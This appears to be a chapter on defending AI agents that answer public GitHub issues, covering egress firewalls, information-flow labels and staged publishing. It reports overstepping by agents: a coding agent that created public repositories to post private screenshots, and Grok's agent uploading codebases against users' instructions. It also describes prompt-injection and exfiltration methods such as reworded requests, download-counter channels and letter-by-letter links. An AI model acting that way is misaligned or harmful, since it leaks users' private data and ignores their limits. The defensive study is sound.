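In July 2026, researchers at the security company Noma showed how an agent much like the issue agent could publish private files without leaking its tokens. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow built with GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system with separate containers discussed in the previous section. Whenever somebody assigned an issue, the agent read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

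The researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting. It included a request for the contents of a file in a private repository. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the same run targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README.

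This was a demonstration on Noma's own repositories, not those of a real organisation, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). The model refused a request planted by an outsider when it stood alone, but complied after a small change of wording made it look like part of a task already under way.

Most of the defences in the previous section would not have helped. The agent didn't need to steal a token or contact an unknown server, because it already had permission to read the private file and used the comment tool as the maintainers intended. GitHub (2026) lists read-only permissions among the product's defaults, but this leak required only read access and a comment that another component published.

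GitHub also limits who can start a workflow. It says that, by default, the person must have write access to the repository. In Noma's test, an automation assigned the issue, so a check on whoever started the run would probably have applied to the automation rather than the issue's author.

GitHub has another filter, which removes untrusted text before the model sees it. It ranks content by the author's relationship to the repository and by whether a maintainer has accepted it. On a public repository, the default admits only content ranked "approved" or higher, which includes anything by owners, members and collaborators, so a stranger's issue should not pass. But maintainers who want an agent to answer the public have to lower the setting, and a bug reporter with no history in the project falls into the lowest level they can admit. GitHub advises reviewing the output of an agent working at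 that level before applying it.

This filter does not keep private files away from the agent. It treats everything in a private repository as approved because outsiders cannot write there. A separate setting lists the repositories the agent can read, and if the maintainers omit it, the agent can read every repository its token can open. Limiting that list to the public repository, or issuing a token for that repository alone, would have prevented the GitLost leak whatever the model did. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi similarly blames a mismatch between where the agent's inputs come from and what its permissions let it access.

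SiliconANGLE reports that GitHub knew of the findings before Noma published them. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* states that GitHub did not respond to questions from The Register and had not added Noma's proposed note to its documentation, which would warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. Forkast reports that GitHub did update its documentation to describe the risky configuration, but issued no security advisory, public statement or entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. These accounts could both be true if GitHub changed the documentation after The Next Web's article, and neither describes a change to the software.

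Whether GitLost is a flaw in GitHub's product or a customer's mistake depends partly on definitions. Noma calls it a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights describes an over-permissioned workflow. The maintainers of such a workflow do choose the token, but GitHub had already acknowledged, in GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, that its system tracked private data but did not yet stop it from reaching unauthorised destinations. GitHub describes other safeguards against such leaks. One checks the agent's output for signs of prompt injection and for leaked secrets. Another, which applies when maintainers supply a custom token, is meant to stop a workflow in a public repository from using that token to access private ones. In Noma's demonstration, the private file still reached a public comment.

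### Three properties that are dangerous together

GitLost repeated a pattern seen about a year earlier, when Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used an issue in a public repository to make an agent disclose private information through GitHub's tool server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination behind such attacks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Stealing private data through prompt injection requires all three, so removing any one of them stops the theft.

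Meta turned this idea into a design rule in *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties and cannot restart with an empty context window, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it covers damage an injected agent can do without sending data anywhere, such as deleting files.

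The rule is easy to apply at the design stage because it doesn't require predicting what an attacker might write. The maintainers can list an agent's tools and inputs and count the properties, which gives three for the GitLost workflow.

Having only two of these properties doesn't make an agent safe, however. An agent that reads strangers' text and posts in public, but has no private data, can still publish abuse under the project's name. An agent with private data and a public outlet can leak by mistake, with no attacker involved. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports a large leak of this kind, which the research group Glow Labs named PixelLeak. Developers had asked coding agents to show that user interface changes worked. GitHub accepts image uploads to pull requests only through a browser, and the agents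 worked from the command line, so some posted the screenshots in public repositories. Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, including customers' billing records.

Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent could not attach its pictures in the private repository, so it created a public one for them. It was trying to complete its task, and no planted text prompted it. The Rule of Two would have allowed an agent that read only its employer's code. Restricting what the token could do would have helped more, since an agent whose token cannot create a public repository has to find another solution or ask. That is hard to arrange on a developer's own laptop, where the agent often uses the developer's login. In 93 per cent of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under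 their own usernames.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control restricts a session based on what the agent has read so far, while the Rule of Two restricts it based on what the agent could do, so information-flow control can permit many sessions that the rule would forbid. Microsoft describes the method in three steps. First, the software labels every piece of data that reaches the agent for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public, or a list of permitted readers). Second, when the agent combines data, the result takes the strictest labels of its sources. Third, before each tool call, a policy engine, which is ordinary software and not a language model, compares the labels with the destination and then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

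Confidentiality labels combine by intersection. In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent has read one email containing sales figures, which Alex and Priya can see, and another email, which Alex and Marco can see. A reply based on both has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without approval. This works even if the model does not identify the figures as confidential, and regardless of whether it included them because of an attack or by accident.

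In the issue agent, a stranger's report would start as untrusted and public, and the agent could answer it from the public code. Once the agent looked up a crash report that only maintainers can see, its whole context would become untrusted and private, and the policy engine would block its next public comment. The same policy would have stopped GitLost when the agent tried to post.

GitHub's version uses sets of secrecy tags, with S(x) denoting the set on x. Under the rules GitHub Next describes, an agent can read a resource r only if S(r) ⊆ S(agent), and can write to a destination d only if S(agent) ⊆ S(d). An agent with permission to read a private repository has that repository's tag. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so the agent cannot comment there, even if it has not opened a private file. Microsoft's prototype for GitHub's command-line agent is less strict. It updates the label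 each time a tool returns data, so an agent that has not yet opened a private file can still post. When GitHub published its design, it enforced only the integrity half, so the secrecy rule that would have blocked the GitLost comment was not in force.

The guarantee depends on the labels and the policy. Both Microsoft and GitHub treat the contents of private repositories as trusted, although an employee may have pasted in a customer's email with planted text. A tool without labels is a gap, and Microsoft notes that its experimental version for the command-line agent doesn't yet cover every tool. One of Microsoft's sample policies lets a message go to new readers whenever everything in the context is trusted. Under that policy, an agent that had read only its employer's private code could still publish a screenshot of it by mistake, as in PixelLeak. A policy that checked the readers every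 time would catch the mistake but would interrupt people more often.

### What the labels cost

If reading any private file blocks all later posts, the agent soon becomes useless. Designers avoid this by keeping untrusted or private text out of the main model's context. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), presents CaMeL, a system that does this with two models. One model receives only the operator's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other has no tools and only extracts values from untrusted text, such as a version number from a bug report. Text planted by an attacker can therefore corrupt a value but can't add a step to the program. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who can read it, and checks a policy before each call.

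If the maintainers built the issue agent this way, a stranger could trick it into looking up the wrong crash report but could not make it open a private repository, because the program contains no step that opens one.

Microsoft's FIDES system applies similar ideas inside the usual agent loop. In the version in Microsoft's Agent Framework, the software puts untrusted tool results into variables, which the main model can pass around without reading. The main model can send a question about the contents to a quarantined second model. It can also reveal the contents in its own context, which then takes on their labels.

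Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Microsoft's article on its newer prototypes gives no completion rates.

The loss would probably be larger for the issue agent, because its actions have to depend on what it reads. CaMeL's planning model can write its program in advance for a task like "email this month's invoice to the accountant". It has more trouble with a bug report, where the next file to open depends on what the report describes. Wang and colleagues tested defences on tasks of this kind and found that those that control the agent's actions could enforce strict boundaries, but often needed up to three times the normal computation or refused so early that the agent could not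 do complex tasks.

### Can a useful agent do without one of the three?

People usually object that both the Rule of Two and information-flow control forbid the most useful agents. The issue agent's job is to read strangers' reports, compare them with private crash data and answer in public, and it would be less helpful if the maintainers removed any one of these. Meta's answer to such cases is supervision, but Microsoft warns that human approval scales poorly and that people who approve many actions become less vigilant.

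The objection applies to some tasks, but not to every job that needs all three properties, because the work can sometimes be split so that no single session has all three. The easiest change is to remove sensitive details from the view the agent reads. If the view contains only error types, versions and locations in the code, the maintainers may be willing to publish all of it. They can then label it public, and the agent has no private data to leak. They need to check the contents carefully first, since an error message can include a password or a user's file name.

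The maintainers can also divide the work between a session that reads the stranger's issue and an ordinary program that searches the database. The session has no access to the database and produces only a version number and an error code, each from a fixed list. The program looks these up and returns one of a few results, such as "known problem, fixed in version 4.2". The session then writes its comment from the issue and that result. An instruction planted in the issue could still make the session choose the wrong code or write a foolish comment, but the private reports never enter its context. The division fails if either side passes free text to the other, because that text could carry instructions to the program or private data back to the session.

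Labels can then limit human approval to drafts from sessions that have read something private. The agent would answer most issues from public code and fixed results without asking anyone. Fewer requests should make it easier for the reviewer to stay attentive, although neither Microsoft nor Meta reports measuring this.

Some answers need to quote a user's crash log because the cause of the fault appears nowhere else. Neither labels nor a division of the work can establish that the quotation is safe to publish, so a maintainer has to read the draft first.

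## Controlling where the agent can send data

An attacker can plant an instruction for the issue agent to send a crash report directly to the attacker's server, without posting anything. An egress firewall can block that request even if the model follows the instruction, because the firewall is ordinary software that runs outside the agent's container and checks each destination against an allowlist. It works best when the allowlist is short and strangers can neither publish on the permitted destinations nor see what reaches them. It is less effective when the allowlist includes a public platform, where strangers can do both.

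### How the firewall handles a request

Suppose a bug report links to a page of documentation and the agent tries to open it. A well-built firewall applies five rules.

1. **No direct route out.** The maintainers attach the agent's container to an internal network where the only way out is through a proxy. A program that ignores its proxy settings and tries to connect directly gets nowhere.
2. **Name lookups go through the proxy.** The domain name system (DNS) translates a site's name into a numerical address. A lookup can travel as far as a server that the domain's owner runs, so the name in the query can itself carry data. The proxy should therefore look up a name only after finding it on the allowlist, and the container should have no other way to look up names.
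3. **The proxy compares the request with the allowlist.** The match should be exact. A rule that accepts any name ending in "example.com" also accepts "notexample.com", which an attacker could register.
4. **The proxy checks redirects again.** A server can answer a request by sending the client to another address, and some trusted sites have pages that will redirect to any address a visitor supplies. The proxy should treat each redirect as a new request.
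5. **The proxy denies everything else.** Default denial covers destinations that nobody thought of and protocols that the agent doesn't need. If the proxy crashes, traffic should stop. The proxy also logs what it refuses, which helps the maintainers notice an attack.

DNS lookups can also bring data in. The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty platform for generative AI. A set-up script in a normal-looking repository fetched a command from a DNS entry and ran it, which gave the attacker control of the developer's machine. The command was never in the repository, so neither scanners nor the agent could see it there. A firewall with all five rules could have stopped this at the lookup or at the connection back to the attacker.

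The agent must not be able to change the firewall's settings. On machines where the host manages the network, Anthropic (2026) has stopped settings files from changing Claude Code's option for whether the proxy resolves host names. The firewall can also have bugs. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* mentions a researcher who accused Anthropic of quietly fixing two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox that could have let attackers bypass its restrictions.

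### Domain, path, method and account

An allowlist can check more than a site's name. The table shows how four kinds of rule might apply to the issue agent.

| What the rule examines | Example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Only the code platform and one documentation site | Data sent to any page on those sites, including pages that outsiders control |
| Path | On the code platform, only the project's own repository | Data in a comment on that repository |
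| Method | Only requests that read, none that write | Data in the address of the page that the agent asks to read |
| Account | Only requests that use the project's own token | Data that the agent sends under the project's name |

Domain rules are the easiest to apply because a proxy can usually identify the destination site without decrypting the connection. To read the path, method or account, it has to decrypt the traffic, as a credential proxy does when it forwards web requests.

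A web request has a method, usually GET for reading a page or POST for submitting something. An agent limited to GET can still send data out, because it writes the address it requests, and whoever runs the server can read that address.

If an attacker can have an account on a permitted site, the rules also need to restrict which account the agent can use there. In the Claude Cowork case described earlier, the agent used the attacker's API key to upload a user's files to an approved address, and a rule on domain, path or method would have allowed the upload.

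### What *Silent Egress* measured

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) compared an allowlist with several other defences. They built a test agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The agent had a secret in its context window and was asked each time to summarise the same web page, which contained planted instructions to make a web request that included the secret.

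The researchers varied where they put the planted text (the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret in one request or in four fragments. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs, and a separate server recorded what it received.

A request reached the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88.1 per cent, slightly below the abstract's figure of about 89 per cent. No request reached it in the 120 control runs with harmless pages. Neither the position of the planted text nor the use of redirects made much difference when the secret was sent in one request.

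In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a check on that answer would have had nothing to find. The researchers did not run such a check, although they write in the abstract that output-based safety checks did not detect these attacks. For the issue agent, the final answer is the public comment, so a filter on comments would miss a password the agent had already sent in a web request.

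The researchers then tested defences on one of the 16 combinations, with the planted text in the body, the page opened directly and the secret sent in one request. Each row below covers 30 runs.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent attempted a request | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
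| Warning and tags together | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| "Redirect detection" | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | 0 |
| All of these | 0 | 0 |

Despite the warning never to follow instructions from web content, the model did so in two-thirds of the runs. Adding tags to the warning reduced the number of such runs from 20 to 17, a difference that could easily be chance. With the allowlist, the model was just as compromised and the agent attempted the request every time, but the software blocked every attempt from reaching the attacker.

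Some of the other results are harder to interpret. "Redirect detection" blocked numerical addresses, certain domain endings such as .xyz, and paths containing words such as "collect" or "leak". It did not analyse redirects, and an attacker could avoid it by choosing an address without these features.

The keyword filter, which checked web addresses for words such as "password" and "token", triggered in only 23.3 per cent of runs. The paper suggests that the model sometimes encoded or reformatted the secret. But an encoded secret should have passed the filter and reached the attacker, and none did, so the other 23 runs remain unexplained.

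The entropy filter blocked long values that looked random. The paper records no attempts while this filter was active and suggests that the model avoided such values. It doesn't explain how the model would have known the filter was active, since the filter examined requests the model had already written. These two results are weak evidence that searching requests for secrets works.

### Splitting the secret

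A request reached the attacker's server in 185 of 240 runs when the planted instructions were to send the secret in four fragments, compared with 238 of 240 when they were to send it all at once. The small model often failed to carry out the longer instructions. A run counted if any request arrived, so these figures don't show how often the attacker received all four fragments.

Lan and colleagues also report that splitting reduced Leak@1, the share of runs in which sensitive data appeared in the first request, from 0.967 to 0.263. Leak@3, the share in which such data appeared in any of the first three requests, fell to 0.158. By the paper's definitions, Leak@3 cannot be lower than Leak@1, because the first request is one of the first three. At least one figure must therefore be wrong or follow a different definition. The 73 per cent reduction in Leak@1 reported in the abstract suggests that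 fragments are harder to recognise, but it is not a reliable measure of how much harder.

The abstract also states that splitting a secret bypasses simple filters, but the researchers tested every defence only against unsplit secrets. The claim is still plausible, because the entropy filter ignored values of ten characters or fewer and each fragment in the paper's example has about four. An allowlist doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks any request to a forbidden destination, however little data the request contains.

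### What a small model and simple attacks can show

The experiment shows that a model can leak a secret through a web request while giving a good answer. The allowlist blocked the requests of an agent that obeyed the planted text in all 30 runs, and it would block the same requests from any model.

The 88 per cent figure is much less general. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound, since cleverer attacks would probably work more often. However, they chose conditions that favoured the attacker, including a minimal system prompt and a secret placed directly in the context window. They note that a larger model might recognise the planted text and refuse, or might follow complicated instructions more reliably. They tested only one model, so the rate for a current commercial agent could be higher or lower.

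The attacks were also non-adaptive, meaning nobody changed them after seeing which defence was in place. This matters little for a warning that already fails in two-thirds of runs, but a great deal for the defences that scored perfectly. The test deliberately used an attacker's domain that no reasonable allowlist would include, and it covered web requests but not DNS. An adaptive attacker would look for a permitted site that could pass data on, and the paper warns about compromised sites and open redirects.

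### A trusted domain that carried data out

A demonstration attack on Claude Code used an approved site without needing to compromise it, according to the security advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). Claude Code's tool for reading web pages had a built-in list of approved domains, which included huggingface.co without specifying a path. The agent could therefore open any page there without asking the user, and an option that restricts the agent's tools did not apply to those requests.

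Anyone can create a repository on Hugging Face, and the site counts how often people download certain files. An attacker could create files there, have the agent request a selection of them that encoded the secret, and work out the secret from the download counts. Putting the secret in the address would have been useless, because an attacker who doesn't run the server can't read its request logs. The allowlist was based on the assumption that only the people who run a reputable domain can learn anything from requests to it, but the download counts let the attacker learn from them too.

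SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* credits the finding to Novee Security, whose researchers planted instructions in public GitHub issues, as a stranger might do to the issue agent. According to Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Anthropic first removed the agent's access to the command line. The researcher, Meged, then got secrets out through read commands that needed no approval, and finally turned to the download counters.

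Severity scores for the flaw vary widely. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* gives it a preliminary 5.3 out of 10 and lists a 9.1 from NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives it 6.0 on a newer version of the scale. NVD's score assumes that the attack needs no user action and lets the attacker alter data as well as read it. The advisory describes only data theft, so the lower scores seem more accurate.

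### How much a choice of address can reveal

If an attacker can see which of N addresses the agent requested, one request carries up to log₂ N bits. A choice among 64 addresses carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

Each character in a random token made of upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits has 62 possible values, so it holds log₂ 62 ≈ 5.95 bits. A 36-character token therefore holds about 214 bits. At 6 bits per request, the agent would need 36 requests to reveal the whole token. If it could choose from 4,096 addresses, each request would carry 12 bits and 18 requests would be enough.

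This assumes that the attacker can see the order of the requests. A download counter shows only a total, so an attacker who relies on counters needs more files or has to keep reading the counts while the agent works. Other visitors' downloads could also add errors. The channel is still practical, because an agent can make hundreds of requests in a session.

Limiting the number of requests helps protect long secrets. If the proxy allowed ten such requests per session, each session could reveal at most 60 of the 214 bits, and nobody could guess the remaining 154. The attacker could open three more issues and collect the rest, unless the token had expired by then. The limit does little to protect short secrets such as a six-digit login code, which holds about 20 bits and fits in four requests.

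Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Ayush Paul used the same principle against a stricter rule in Anthropic's Claude. Claude could open an address only if the user had supplied it, a web search had returned it, or a page from one of those sources had linked to it. This prevented Claude from inventing an address with private data in it. Paul built a page with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a false explanation of why the agent should use them to spell out its user's name. The rule permitted every link, and each choice among the 26 letters carried about 4.7 bits of information. Claude gave away the user's name, employer and home town. Anthropic told Paul that it had already identified the problem internally, and it responded by stopping the agent from following links on external pages.

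### What the Claude Code fix changed

Claude Code's fix is only partly documented. *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes a related change in version 2.1.162, released on 3 June 2026. Previously, the built-in list of approved domains overrode the user's own rules, so explicitly denying a domain on the list did not protect the user. Since that version, an explicit rule to deny a domain, allow it or ask first takes precedence over the list.

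That change helps only people who have written a rule for the relevant domain. The advisory lists version 2.1.162 as vulnerable and 2.1.163, released a day later, as fixed, so Anthropic must have changed something else. Ishikawa's summary of 2.1.163 includes two fixes to permission rules, but neither concerns Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether Anthropic removed that domain from the list or restricted it to certain paths.

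Either change would close this route, but another permitted site with public counters could create the same problem. Maintainers can reduce the risk by checking, for each permitted site, who can create pages there and who can see visits to them. They also need to check which version they are running. Users with automatic updates received the fix, but Red Hat notes that one of its products shipped version 2.1.138 inside a container.

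### Link previews and remote images

A firewall around the agent's container checks only the requests that come from that container. If the agent posts a comment containing a link or an image from another site, other machines may request that address. Many chat and social platforms fetch a linked page to build a preview, and a reader's browser loads the images in a post. If the address includes a secret, these requests send it to whoever runs the server at that address.

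An attacker can read a secret posted in a public comment, so link previews and images matter more when the attacker can't see the post, such as one in a private channel. They also make deleting the post less useful, because a platform may fetch the preview as soon as the post appears. Some platforms load images through their own servers, which hides the reader's IP address from the attacker but still passes on the image's URL and any data hidden in it.

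A program that displays a file for the user can also leak data before anybody posts anything. Cybernews describes a flaw that Noma Labs found in the preview pane of Claude Code's desktop application. A repository contained a web page that looked like a routine test report but included malicious code. When Claude opened the page in the preview pane, the code could read files containing keys and send them to an attacker's server without a new permission request. The pane had three protections, including one against running scripts and a filter on outgoing requests. The software handled files larger than 256 KB differently and didn't apply the script protection to them, and the researchers also got around the request filter. Anthropic's first patch left another way to exploit the pane, which a later version fixed.

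The maintainers of the issue agent can have the publishing program remove remote images and turn links into plain text, or accept links only to a fixed list of addresses. The list has to specify whole addresses, because allowing any path on a trusted domain would bring back the Hugging Face problem. The page where maintainers review drafts needs the same restrictions, because opening a draft could otherwise send the secret out before the maintainer decides whether to publish it.

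### Destinations that have to be on the list

The firewall must let every agent reach some destinations, usually including the model provider. Hackaday reports that Cereblab found xAI's Grok coding agent uploading whole codebases to the company's servers, even after users had told it not to upload a file. The uploads included each project's full history, with any credentials that developers had accidentally committed and later deleted. An allowlist that checked only domains and permitted xAI's would have allowed these uploads. A path rule might have distinguished them from ordinary model calls if the two used different addresses.

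For an agent that posts in public, the platform is another such destination, and path rules are less useful there. The issue agent sends the same kind of POST request to the project's repository, with the same project token, whether its comment contains a helpful diagnosis or a database password. Rules on domain, path, method and account can't distinguish the two requests, because only the comment text differs.

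A proxy that decrypts the traffic could search that text, but it would make the same kinds of errors as any text filter. A much simpler check at Anthropic suggests how disruptive those errors can be. The company made Claude Code ask the user before a web or shell tool call sent their account email address to the network. Within a week, the company narrowed the check to one kind of shell command so that scheduled runs would no longer stop to wait for an answer.

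When a separate component publishes the comments, as in GitHub's design, the maintainers can set the firewall to block all of the agent's direct writes to the platform. This prevents the agent from posting in the wrong repository or under another account. The publishing component still needs access to the platform, and it will post whatever text it receives unless something checks the draft first.

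## Holding posts for checks before publication

Staged publishing prevents the agent from posting directly, because only the separate program that checks its drafts has the posting token. A planted instruction can still get a password into a draft, but the draft must pass checks that the agent cannot alter or skip.

### From a proposal to a comment

When a stranger reports a crash, the issue agent's run could go as follows.

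1. The agent reads the issue and the code with a token that cannot write anything.
2. It calls a commenting tool. The tool adds a record to a file and contacts nobody.
3. The agent's job ends, and the platform hands the file to a new job.
4. The new job checks each record against rules that the maintainers wrote in advance.
5. It posts the comment with its own token, or refuses and logs the reason.

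The record for an ordinary reply might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "add_comment",
  "item_number": 482,
  "body": "This crash matches a known fault in version 4.1. Updating to 4.2 should fix it."
}
```

The agent has to stop before the checks begin. If it kept running, it could change a draft that had already passed, or try different wordings until one got through. An attacker can still experiment more slowly by opening another issue and seeing whether a comment appears.

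Most of the checks can be deterministic, meaning they always give the same result for the same record and don't use a language model to interpret the text.

| Check | Rule for the issue agent | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Only new comments | Yes |
| Destination | Only the issue that started the run | Yes |
| Number | One comment per run | Yes |
| Length | At most 2,000 characters | Yes |
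| Links and markup | No hidden text, and links only to listed addresses | Yes |
| Known secret formats | No string that matches a pattern for a key or token | Yes |
| Meaning | Nothing that the project would want to keep private | No, a model or a person has to judge |

The publishing job should take the issue number from the platform's record of what started the run. If it took the number from the proposal, a planted instruction could send the comment to a different issue.

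A deterministic check can still be wrong, but planted text cannot override it. But it tests only the form of a post. The first three checks would have let through the GitLost comment that Levi described, because it was a single comment on the issue that had started the run.

### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub calls this mechanism "safe outputs" in its Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *Error Reference* states that the agent's GitHub tool server is read-only and that maintainers cannot change this. All writes must go through the buffer.

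GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, divides the work between two programs. A gateway runs beside the agent, checks the structure of each proposal and adds it to a file. A processor with permission to write runs in a later job. The file passes between them through GitHub Actions' storage service for workflow files. The specification forbids sending proposals through environment variables, network connections or shared folders, because the storage service controls access, keeps a log and makes tampering evident.

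On a public repository, however, signed-in GitHub users can normally download the files that a workflow stores, so a password in the buffer could leak before the processor starts. GitHub puts a redaction step between the agent and the later jobs, but this step protects the buffer only if it runs before the upload.

The processor checks structure, number, content, links and destination, in that order, and contacts GitHub only if the proposal passes. The agent stops before any issue it proposes has been created and numbered, so it refers to the issue by a temporary name, which the processor replaces with the issue number.

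Maintainers choose which operations the agent can propose and how many of each. For the operations they enable, the default limits per run are one comment, one new issue and ten review comments on lines of code, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. If they configure no outputs, the agent can still open one issue unless they turn that off, and on a public repository anyone can read that issue.

The caps apply to each run separately. A stranger who opens thirty issues can start thirty runs, each with its own comment, so the maintainers need another limit on how often the agent runs. The length limits are also too high to stop leaks, since the body of a new issue can have 65,000 characters, enough for about 1,600 forty-character keys.

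GitHub's content cleaning edits most drafts instead of refusing them. It escapes markup tags, strips control characters and removes HTML comments (notes in a page's source that browsers don't display). It replaces links to unlisted sites with "(redacted)". GitHub labels its steps for filtering operations, moderating content and removing secrets as deterministic.

The October specification adds a privacy rule that requires the gateway to restrict what goes to public destinations when a workflow can process private data, unless the maintainers explicitly opt out. When GitHub first described its secrecy labels, they did not yet enforce such a restriction. The specification gives no measurements of how well the rule works.

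### A model that checks the draft

GitHub runs a separate threat-detection job, in which a language model checks for problems that fixed rules miss. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes three yes-or-no findings: prompt injection, a leaked secret and a malicious code change. The job runs by default whenever maintainers use safe outputs, but they can turn it off. They can also add conventional scanners before or after the model, or use only those scanners.

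Each stage has a different view of the run.

| Stage | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The issue, the code and the results of its tool calls | Its own working files and the buffer |
| Gateway | Each proposal as the agent submits it | The buffer |
| Threat-detection job | The buffered proposals, any code changes and the original prompt | Nothing on the platform |
| Publishing job | The buffered proposals and the maintainers' rules | Whatever its token allows |

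The detection model has no access to the live repository or the original agent's running state. This protects the check from a compromised agent, but it also limits what the model can detect. If the draft quotes a private file, the text alone may not show where the quote came from.

By default, the detection job uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, with different instructions. It also has to read the agent's draft, which may contain text planted to mislead the checker. GitHub's description doesn't include figures for how many leaks the job catches or how many harmless drafts it stops.

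### When a check fails or crashes

A failed check doesn't always mean that nothing gets published. GitHub's documents describe several outcomes.

| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| A proposal has the wrong structure | The gateway returns an error and records nothing |
| The agent proposes too many posts of one type | The processor refuses the whole batch |
| A comment links to an unlisted site | The processor removes the link and publishes the rest |
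| A proposal names a forbidden repository | The processor refuses that proposal |
| One line of the buffer is unreadable | The processor skips it and handles the others |
| The buffer file is missing | The publishing job fails |
| The detection model reports a threat, or crashes | The workflow stops, or in "warn mode" the comment goes out with a notice |

The last row matters most for credentials. According to *Threat Detection*, the workflow stops if the model finds a threat or the detection process fails. The October specification describes a warn mode in which the publishing job posts the comment in either case. If the model reports a threat, the comment carries a prominent caution and the label "agentic threat detected". If the model crashes or returns an unreadable answer, the comment carries a warning about the detection engine.

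Warn mode makes sense for a pull request because the proposed code does little harm until somebody merges it, and the warning prompts reviewers to look closely first. A comment containing a password does harm as soon as it appears, and a warning above it would, if anything, help a stranger find the password.

The specification's warn mode does not seem to have been designed mainly to keep secrets. After a threat finding, the software can still publish a comment, but it must refuse to add a label or close an issue, even though neither would usually reveal a password. Maintainers of an agent that posts in public should check which mode their workflow uses and test it by making the detector fail on purpose. If the detector crashes, the issue agent should not post its comment. An outage at the model provider would then stop replies until somebody fixes it, which seems tolerable for a tool that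 answers bug reports.

Refusals can also create public posts. GitHub reports failed runs as issues by default. These reports leave out raw logs because they may contain secrets, but they can include the agent's stated reason, shortened and redacted. Text from a compromised agent could therefore become public even after the publishing job refused its comment. Maintainers can turn these reports off or send them to another repository, ideally a private one.

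### Which posts a person should read

GitHub advises human review for critical operations and offers a setting that requires approval before execution. But a person who approves a run before the agent starts can't check the post, because the agent hasn't written it yet.

A stronger arrangement withholds the posting token until somebody approves the finished draft. GitHub can do this with a protected environment, which releases its credentials to a job only after certain conditions are met, such as approval by a named reviewer. The same setting also covers a job that runs before the agent, so a reviewer may get one request before there is a draft to review and another when the draft is ready.

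Approval is most worthwhile where the deterministic checks can't settle whether the content is safe to publish. For the issue agent, that includes:

- a draft from a session that has read private data;
- a post with an image or another attachment;
- a post to a destination that the agent hasn't used before;
- a draft that a scanner or the detection model has flagged.

A reply that the agent chose from a fixed list doesn't need review before it is posted, because the maintainers approved the wording when they wrote the list.

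The reviewer has to see everything a stranger could extract from the post, and the formatted version may hide some of it. HTML comments don't appear on the page, but people can find them in the source. A link can show one address and lead to another. A collapsed section looks like a single line until opened, and GitHub uses one for the structured data an agent can add to a new issue. By default, a new issue can also have up to ten attachments of one megabyte each. The review page should show the raw text beside the formatted version, along with the full address of every link and the contents of every attachment. It should also list the private sources the agent read, so that the reviewer knows what to look for.

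Approval should apply to one exact version of the post. The review software can record a hash of the text and attachments, and the publisher can refuse anything with a different hash. Cleaning has to happen before the review, or the publisher will post text that the reviewer didn't approve.

The page must also be private. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a preview in which the run summary lists the operations that would have taken place. GitHub suggests trying a workflow on real events this way, adjusting it until the output looks right and then switching the preview off. This is useful for testing, but it doesn't protect posts made afterwards. GitHub's specification also lists public workflow logs among the places where private data can leak, so on a public repository the preview needs checking too.

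Microsoft's warning about inattentive reviewers is plausible, but there seem to be no published measurements of how often reviewers miss a secret in an agent's post, or of how that rate changes with their workload. A made-up example shows why workload might matter. Suppose an agent writes twenty drafts a day and one in 500 contains something private. A reviewer who reads them all will see a leak about once every twenty-five days. If the reviewer sees only the two drafts a day labelled riskiest, and those include every leak, they will see just as many leaks while reading a tenth as many drafts, so about one draft in fifty will need refusing.

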